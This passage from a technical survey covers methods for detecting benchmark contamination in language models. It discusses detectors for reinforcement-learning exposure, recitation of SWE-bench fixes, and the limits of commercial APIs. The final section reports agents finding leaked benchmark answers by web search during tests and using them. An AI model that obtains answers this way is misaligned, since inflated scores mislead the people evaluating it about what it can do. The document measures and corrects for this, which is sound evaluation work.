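3. Compare the two sequences:

$$\text{score} = \cos\big(\text{pad}(E_1), \text{pad}(E_2)\big) \times \frac{\min(|E_1|,|E_2|)}{\max(|E_1|,|E_2|)}$$

Padding adds zeros to the shorter sequence until the lengths match. The fraction lowers the score when one answer is much longer than the other. A high score means the model was uncertain at the same positions both times, which Tao and colleagues take as a sign that training has limited it to one path. Halving all the entropies in one answer would not change the cosine, so a uniform fall in entropy does not raise the score by itself.

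The comparison goes position by position, so a small shift can lower the score. Suppose $E_1$ is (0, 2, 0, 1). If the second answer has the same pattern with one extra token near the end, (0, 2, 0, 0, 1), the cosine is 0.8 and the score is 0.64. If the extra token is at the beginning, (0, 0, 2, 0, 1), the score is 0. Real answers are much longer and have few entropies of exactly zero, but an added opening phrase could still cause the comparison to miss a repeated line of reasoning.

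The table shows AUCs on RL-MIA. Tao and colleagues applied the older detectors to the model's own answers because RLVR does not train the model on the question. "Entropy with prefix" is their variant of ReCaLL. It adds unrelated text before the question and measures changes in entropy instead of likelihood.

| Detector | AIME 2024, Qwen | AIME 2025, Qwen | K&K, Qwen | SAT, Qwen | Average, Qwen | Average, DeepSeek |
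|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Min-K% | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| ReCaLL | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Entropy with prefix | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Self-Critique | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The perplexity of a model's own answers performed close to chance on average as a test for contamination in both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (Qwen) and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct (DeepSeek), even though reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) had raised the probability of rewarded answers.

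The AIME results are the least certain. With 15 members and 15 non-members, an AUC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.094, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.54 to 0.90. Every other detector in those two columns except Min-K% scored within that interval or just below it. The larger puzzle sets are more informative. Tao and colleagues resampled the SAT puzzles and obtained an interval of 0.56 to 0.76 for Self-Critique on Qwen. If chance errors in the four Qwen tests are independent, the interval for their average AUC is about 0.62 to 0.77. Self-Critique therefore detected something in these training runs, but its accuracy on competition problems is poorly known.

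When the prompt asked for an unconventional solution without showing the first answer, detection fell to near chance, so the method depends on giving the model a specific answer to depart from. Rewording the request in five ways changed the AUC only slightly. An auditor does not need the full distribution at each token. On AIME 2025, the AUC was 0.70 with just the top three candidates and 0.72 with the top 50.

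### Conflicting results from new training runs

Zhang and colleagues trained the same two models on the RL-MIA puzzles and tested Self-Critique again, along with their own detector, Min-kNN Distance, which needs only the model's text output. The auditor samples 32 answers to a question and computes the edit distance between every pair, divided by the length of the longer answer. The auditor then takes each answer's distance to its nearest neighbour and averages the ten smallest of these distances to get the score. A low score suggests exposure.

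This measure suits a model that has several standard solutions to a problem. If the 32 answers form three groups of near copies, each answer has a close neighbour in its own group. CDD compares samples only with the greedy answer, so it would miss the similarity within the two groups that don't resemble that answer.

| Model and puzzles | Self-Critique (Tao and colleagues) | Self-Critique (Zhang and colleagues) | Min-kNN Distance |
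|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, K&K | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Qwen, K&K | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek, SAT | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Qwen, SAT | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

In the second set of results, Self-Critique performs close to chance. Differences in training could explain this, because how well a method detects convergence depends on how much training narrowed the model's answers. Either way, an auditor cannot predict from a single published AUC how well Self-Critique will work on a new model.

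Zhang and colleagues also tested four publicly released reasoning models, and Min-kNN Distance had an AUC between 0.66 and 0.76. The members came from each model's training data, while most of the non-members came from AIME and other difficult competition sets. Harder problems tend to produce longer and more varied answers, so the detector could score well by recognising difficulty. When the researchers paraphrased one model's training questions, the AUC barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.71. They interpret this as robustness to rewording, but a detector of difficulty would give a similar result, since paraphrasing a problem does not make it harder. The puzzle results avoid most of this confound and are better evidence, although an AUC of 0.57 on about a hundred puzzles is consistent with chance.

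### Comparing the model with its earlier checkpoint

If the developer has released the model from before RLVR, an auditor can compare it with the final model on each question. Liu and colleagues do this with Divergence-in-Behavior Auditing (DIBA). It samples eight answers from each model and uses a checker to see whether the success rate rose. It also measures how far the token probabilities moved. If $r$ is a token's earlier probability divided by its new one, the token contributes $r - \log r - 1$, which is zero when the probability stayed the same and 0.19 when it doubled. A classifier combines these measures with two others based on the change in likelihood.

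DIBA had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.84 on the four models trained on MATH problems. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it detected between 7% and 15% of members, many times more than the likelihood scores did. But its classifier was trained on labelled members and non-members of the same kind, which an outside auditor rarely has. Liu and colleagues describe this setting as an upper bound. A classifier trained on one model size usually worked on the other, but classifiers transferred much less reliably between GRPO and DAPO.

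Their results also test the prediction that mastered questions leave no trace. They sorted the questions by how often the models solved them in the sampled answers, and trained a separate classifier for each group:

| Questions | GRPO, 3B | GRPO, 7B | DAPO, 3B | DAPO, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved, before and after | 0.551 | 0.525 | 0.518 | 0.485 |
| Never solved, before or after | 0.687 | 0.661 | 0.559 | 0.528 |
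| All others | 0.765 | 0.877 | 0.912 | 0.937 |

Questions that the models always solved were nearly undetectable, as expected from their zero advantages. These made up 38% of the questions for the larger GRPO model. Questions that the models never solved should also be hard to detect, because eight wrong answers have zero advantages too, and for DAPO detection was close to chance. The higher AUCs for GRPO may come from its penalty for diverging from the reference model, which DAPO omits, or from occasional correct answers during training.

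DIBA's AUC started near chance and rose as training widened the gap between the model's success rates on training questions and held-out questions. This gap plays the same role as the generalisation gap in Yeom and colleagues' analysis of the loss. If training improves the model equally on both groups of questions, comparing success rates cannot distinguish them. Most of the detector's false positives were easy questions that the model had come to answer more reliably without training on them.

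Tao and colleagues put half of the GSM8K test set, which many models have seen in pretraining, into the reinforcement learning data of a small Qwen model. Self-Critique detected which questions had been used with an AUC of 0.59 on the full test set, 0.88 on the tenth of the questions that showed the least sign of pretraining exposure, and 0.54 on a random tenth. They conclude that pretraining contamination obscures contamination from reinforcement learning. The effect of mastery could also explain this result, because if a model remembers a question from pretraining and answers it correctly every time, reinforcement learning has nothing to change. Auditors would then find it hardest to detect reinforcement learning on the benchmarks that had already leaked most widely.

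### Reading internal layers with LaRA

Gwak and colleagues look for contamination in the model's internal layers instead of its output. Each layer of a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers. Their method, LaRA, has another model write similar questions with different numbers, then removes a key piece of information from the original and from each similar question. It measures three things at every layer:

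- how far the representation of the original moves when the information disappears, compared with the similar questions;
- whether it moves in the same direction as they do;
- how much it varies when the incomplete question is reworded.

LaRA standardises these measures against questions known to be clean, then averages the results. It requires access to the model's internal layers, so an auditor can't use it through a commercial interface.

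The main test covered three released models. For each model, the members were 30 problems from its own reinforcement learning data, and the non-members were the 30 problems of AIME 2026.

| Detector | Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | LIMR | Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Self-Critique | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| LaRA | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

No detector did well on all three models, and none clearly beat chance on Olmo. The successes on Eurus and LIMR are hard to interpret because the members and non-members came from different sources. Gwak and colleagues tried to match the two groups by choosing olympiad-level members, but one of the members they print only requires finding the percentage by which $8.50 exceeds $5.50, which is far easier than any AIME problem.

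The reported accuracies show that the members and the AIME 2026 problems differed before reinforcement learning began. Given five attempts at each problem, Eurus's base model solved 8 of the 30 members but only 1 of the 30 AIME 2026 problems. For LIMR, the figures were 6 and 0. The base model also assigned a higher average log-probability to the correct answers for members. The AUCs on LIMR, 0.73 for perplexity and 0.80 for LaRA, could therefore reflect easier problems rather than training on the members. Running LaRA on the base model would help separate these explanations, because any difference it found there could not come from the later training.

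In a better-controlled test, reported in an appendix, Gwak and colleagues took both members and non-members from the RL-MIA puzzles and trained Eurus and LIMR on the members. LaRA had AUCs of 0.62 to 0.72 on Eurus and 0.78 to 0.82 on LIMR, compared with 0.58 to 0.66 and 0.46 to 0.53 for Self-Critique. Because both groups contained the same kind of puzzle, this is much stronger evidence that LaRA responds to exposure. Some doubt remains because Tao and colleagues took the members from the published puzzle sets but generated new non-members. A blind classifier could check whether the two groups differ in their text.

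LaRA's explanation is less well supported than its results on the puzzles. The score treats a high value of the directional measure as a sign of contamination, but in the paper's layer-by-layer analysis of LIMR, contaminated questions had lower values than clean ones. Treating high values as the sign of contamination may therefore not work for other models.

Dai and colleagues also tested how well a model's internal layers could predict the reference solution, and found almost nothing specific to members after RLVR. When they used the model's own output step to make predictions from the deep layers, SFT improved prediction by 0.182 nats more for members than for non-members. After RLVR, the difference was 0.028 nats. This doesn't directly contradict LaRA, which measures reactions to altered questions and never uses the reference solution. But it does show that an auditor with access to internal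 layers can still miss contamination by testing them for the wrong text.

### Preference data

A developer could expose a model to a benchmark during preference tuning by pairing a correct answer to a test question, marked as preferred, with a wrong one. Some tuning methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train directly on the two written answers. In that case the auditor has fixed texts to score, and it is more plausible that training left a trace in their likelihoods than it is with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

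Liu and colleagues describe a membership test for such pairs, PREMIA, which compares the tuned model with the reference model from before tuning:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p_M(\text{preferred} \mid q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\text{preferred} \mid q)} - \frac{p_M(\text{rejected} \mid q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected} \mid q)}$$

If tuning doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the score is $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$. If neither probability changed, the score is 0. A general improvement in style could also raise the score on unseen pairs, so an auditor still needs comparable pairs that were not used in tuning. The test also requires both answers, so an auditor who has only a benchmark question cannot compute the score if the developer had another model write the answers.

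Self-Critique needs only the question. Tao and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after preference tuning with four methods, and its AUC ranged from 0.62 to 0.70, compared with 0.45 to 0.56 for perplexity. They calculated perplexity on the model's own responses, not on the answers in the preference data, so the result does not rule out a likelihood trace from preference tuning.

### Pretraining exposure mistaken for gains from RLVR

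Pretraining contamination can also distort conclusions about reinforcement learning. Several studies reported that RLVR improved Qwen2.5 models on mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards were random or wrong. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the model could not have learned to solve the problems from them. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the models were recalling benchmark questions from pretraining.

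Each model received the first 60% of a question and continued the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly for 54.6% of MATH-500, and its continuation contained the correct answer for 53.6%. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the questions and answered 2% of them correctly. Its completion rate was 20% for AIME 2024 and zero for AIME 2025. Predictable wording cannot easily explain such a sharp difference between old and new problems, so the results are strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining data included the older ones.

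Formatting accounted for part of the apparent gain. The Qwen base models did much worse on MATH-500 with the standard chat template than without it, and much of their improvement during RLVR only brought them back to the score they got without the template. Random rewards still raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they helped Llama little or not at all.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic expressions that could not have been in the pretraining data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance on these expressions. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly damaged performance. The model's answers before and after training with spurious rewards overlapped more on MATH-500 than on the new arithmetic. The researchers conclude that spurious rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

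A jump in a benchmark score during RLVR therefore does not show that the benchmark was in the reinforcement learning data. Kocyigit and Yildirim likewise found that the effect of pretraining contamination on the score could reappear after GRPO on other questions. The arithmetic experiment does not completely rule out Wu and colleagues' alternative hypothesis, that Qwen benefits from spurious rewards because it is good at mathematics. Long calculations require different skills from competition problems, so random rewards might help with one and not the other. New competition problems as difficult as those in MATH-500 would provide a closer comparison.

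## Closed models, and answers found during the test

Researchers ran almost all of these tests on open models, where they could compute any probability they wanted. Companies keep the weights of the leading commercial models private, so an auditor gets only what the interface returns. Many detectors need probabilities that the interface doesn't return, so they can't be used on these models, however accurate they are.

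| What the interface must return | Scores that need it |
|---|---|
| Probability of each token in a supplied text | Loss, zlib score, DC-PDD, reference models, neighbours, ReCaLL, Min-K%, CoDeC, the test for a preferred order |
| Whole distribution at each position of a supplied text | Min-K%++, Gap-K%, SURP |
| Probability of each token in the model's own answer | Perplexity of the model's answers |
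| Top few candidates at each position of the model's own answer | Self-Critique |
| Text only | CDD, Min-kNN Distance, tests of verbatim recitation |

The first two rows contain most of the detectors, all of which require the model to score text it did not write. An auditor can't substitute for this scoring by asking the model to repeat a benchmark question and reading the probabilities of the repeated tokens, because any competent model can copy from its prompt. Those probabilities would be close to 1 whether or not the model had trained on the question.

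### What commercial interfaces return

OpenAI's *Create completion*, which documents an older interface, describes an "echo" option that returns the prompt along with the model's continuation. Shi and colleagues needed this kind of access to compute Min-K% with GPT-3. The page names only three models, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for all of them. In November, they were no longer on its list of upcoming shutdowns, so they are probably no longer available.

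The chat interface is more restrictive. It returns log-probabilities only for tokens in the model's visible message, with at most 20 candidates per position, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, which lists models up to GPT-5.4. If the model writes a token outside the top 20, its log-probability appears as −9999. This placeholder would badly distort an average, especially in Min-K%, which selects the least likely tokens.

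Even this access is limited for reasoning models. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user writing about *GPT-5.1/5.2* got log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, but not when the answer also had to follow a fixed format. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reports that GPT-5.4 returned 20 candidates but GPT-5.4-mini did not.

In July 2025, Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI service, covering the chosen token and its top alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Newer models seem to have lost the feature. The forum post *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* quotes an error message that Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not support it, although the same request had worked before. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* (J_Kvt) reports the same problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash, but not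 with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. These user reports don't establish whether Google made the change deliberately.

OpenAI will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer without hidden reasoning, in January 2027, and GPT-5.1 in April. An audit that is possible today may therefore be impossible to repeat in a few months.

### Hidden reasoning

OpenAI's chat interface reports how many reasoning tokens a model used but gives no probabilities for them. These may be the most informative tokens for a model fine-tuned on worked solutions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* found that loss detected such contamination better when computed on the reasoning than on the text after it, which is all an auditor of a closed model can see.

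Turning off a model's reasoning may make its token probabilities available again, but the model then answers directly. Self-Critique, which compares token entropy across two attempts at a problem, was designed to detect a narrow path of reasoning. Nobody has shown that this narrowing can still be detected in direct answers.

Hidden reasoning also affects detectors that use only text. CDD, which measures how often sampled answers nearly match the greedy one, would compare only the visible answers. If each answer is a single number, CDD is prone to the same false positives as on other short answers.

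### Estimating the missing probabilities

When the interface returns only the top $K$ candidates, an auditor can approximate the token entropy by adding up their terms:

$$H_t^{(K)} = -\sum_{v \in \text{top } K} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

The error depends on $r$, the total probability of the candidates left out. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and the top 20 candidates, the missing terms add 0.05 to 0.16 nats to the entropy if $r$ is 0.01, and 1.0 to 3.8 nats if $r$ is 0.3. The approximation is therefore good where the model is confident and poor where it is very uncertain. For GPT-4, Li and colleagues spread the remaining probability evenly over the vocabulary, which gives the upper end of each range.

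For Self-Critique, the loss of accuracy was small. Tao and colleagues measured its AUC with different numbers of candidates:

| Problems | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 0.702 | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.716 | 0.716 |
| Knights & Knaves | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.664 | 0.661 | 0.658 |

With 15 members and 15 non-members, the AIME test compares 225 pairs, so the results for K = 3 and K = 50 differ by only three pairs. OpenAI's limit of 20 candidates would not have worsened the result here. But the experiment used visible answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't show that the method works on a commercial model with hidden reasoning.

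If the interface returns no probabilities, an auditor can estimate them for short answers by sampling. For example, if a model chooses option C 70% of the time, an auditor can estimate that share to within about 8 percentage points from 128 samples, the most that OpenAI's chat interface returns per request. Sampling fails for long texts. A model that gives each token of a 100-token solution a probability of 0.9 will write the whole solution about once in 38,000 samples, so an auditor would usually see no copies, even though the loss is only 0.11 per token.

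CDD and Min-kNN Distance avoid this problem by comparing whole answers with one another, but they need many answers per question. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions, CDD requires 51,000 answers and Min-kNN Distance requires 32,000. At 5,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, CDD would use 255 million tokens. OpenAI charges for every sample, including its hidden reasoning. It also warns that newer reasoning models may not support every setting, so an auditor may be unable to set the temperature CDD was designed for.

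### What models reproduced from SWE-bench Verified

An auditor who can see only a model's text output can also test whether the model reproduces details it could hardly have guessed. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. The reference answer is the programmers' original fix, called the gold patch.

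OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first saw signs of contamination in its own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the project in question, had added this parameter in about version 4.1 or 4.2.

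OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. It had up to 15 turns to try different prompts, and could also write the beginning of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much about the task, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

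OpenAI found strong evidence of contamination in all three models, but the published examples differ in how much they prove.

Gemini's example is the most convincing, because nobody could work out the bug from the task ID alone. Given only the ID of a Django task, Gemini described the bug, which concerned line breaks at the end of usernames, and wrote a patch that matched the original fix, including the line numbers.

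GPT-5.2 received part of the description, which said that Django should not query the database when the username is missing. It produced the condition that the fix added, including a check for a missing password, which the hint did not mention. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 inserted the lines earlier in the function, before the code that looks for the username elsewhere. A good programmer might also think to check the password, so this example is weaker evidence of contamination.

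Claude named the right file and function for a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, and reproduced four lines of code with the comment above them. This is strong evidence that Claude had trained on Astropy's code, but it doesn't show that Claude had seen the gold patch. The patch deletes those lines, so they were in the version that every model receives at the start of the task. GPT-5's prompt had also described the behaviour that the patch removed.

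Recitation of this kind can prove that a model trained on some copy of a text, and the auditor doesn't need to estimate the text's likelihood. Instead, the auditor must judge whether the model could have guessed the details. Recitation does not identify the source, which could be the benchmark, the project's own history or a discussion of the bug. The source matters less when interpreting a score, because a model that has memorized the fix has an advantage wherever it learned it.

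OpenAI also reports that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but it doesn't say how much more likely, or how many tasks each model could reproduce. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the published examples are not enough to determine how much of that rise came from models having seen the tasks.

Faulty tests increase the advantage of having seen the original fix on this benchmark. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and 59.4% had serious flaws. Some tests required a particular function name or checked for features that the task description didn't mention. Such tests may reject a correct solution, but a model that has memorized the original fix can still pass them. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same questioning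 found fewer and milder cases there, and no model produced a complete gold patch, though this is only weak evidence of less contamination.

### Answers found through web search

A model can also benefit from leaked answers that were never in its training data. If it can search the web during a test, it may find a page with the question and the answer. Researchers call this search-time contamination.

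Finding an answer during the test doesn't change the model's weights, so no score based on a trace of training can detect it. If the model never trained on the suspect items, the drop in loss $\Delta(x)$ is zero, and an auditor who later queries the model without search gets exactly the probabilities of a clean model. Scoring the answers it wrote during the test would be misleading, because a model is confident about an answer it has just read. Repeated attempts might also agree because the model found the same page each time.

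Evidence that a model found answers during the test is in the logs of what it searched for and read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a check of these logs for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. Anthropic blocked known sources of leaks and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, review every transcript. Staff then read the flagged transcripts and marked confirmed cases as wrong. An improved version of the check later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

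In March 2026, Anthropic also corrected its results on BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions that require web research. The new check flagged 11 "unintended solutions" by the multi-agent version of the system. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. Eight answers were still correct, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered it by 0.87 points. For the single-agent version, Anthropic marked three flagged answers as wrong without rerunning the questions. Rerunning the questions measures inflation better, because a model that found a leaked answer might have solved the question without it.

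Leaks are much more common on older benchmarks. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six sets of medical questions, mostly with Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose searches and reasoning are visible. They looked for three kinds of leak: search results that point to a benchmark, found by matching web addresses; pages that contain the question, found by measuring the longest stretch of text shared with it; and pages that contain both question and answer, found by having a language model judge each page. On one benchmark, human reviewers confirmed every answer leak the judge flagged, but the judge missed about 17% of the actual answer leaks.

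With a complete log, they could compare the agent's answer when it found a leaked answer with its answer one turn later:

| Benchmark | Times the agent found an answer | Correct at that turn | Correct one turn later |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 769 | 19% | 79% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 56 | 18% | 82% |
| MedQA | 39 | 8% | 90% |
| MedXpertQA | 25 | 8% | 48% |

Part of the increase comes from scoring a turn with no answer as wrong, but the agent clearly also used what it found. Finding only a benchmark's address did not consistently help, so checking only for visits to sites that host benchmarks would not measure the problem accurately.

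The effect on the final score was much smaller. The agent found answers to nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions and got about 95% of those questions right. It got 90% right when no benchmark page appeared in its searches, and 84% when only the address of such a page appeared. If it would have got 84% or 90% of the leaked questions right without finding the answers, the leaks raised its overall score by 1 to 2.5 percentage points.

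Wang and colleagues report that scores on questions from Humanity's Last Exam were inflated by up to 4%. This matches the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions for which no benchmark page appeared. But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points. The rest of the difference may be because the questions for which a benchmark page appeared were easier.

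Commercial agents are harder to audit because they hide most of their search process. For Gemini Deep Research, the researchers had only the final answer, a summary and a list of the pages it had visited. They searched those pages for the first 100 MedQA questions and found both the question and its answer in 60 cases. Gemini scored 99% with search and 97% without it, so the leaks had little room to raise its score. The list of pages also doesn't show whether Gemini had reached an answer before it found the leak.

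Wang and colleagues recommend testing all agents on the same closed collection of documents, but such a collection can also contain leaked answers. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search mainly curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, retrieved no leaked answers to MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.
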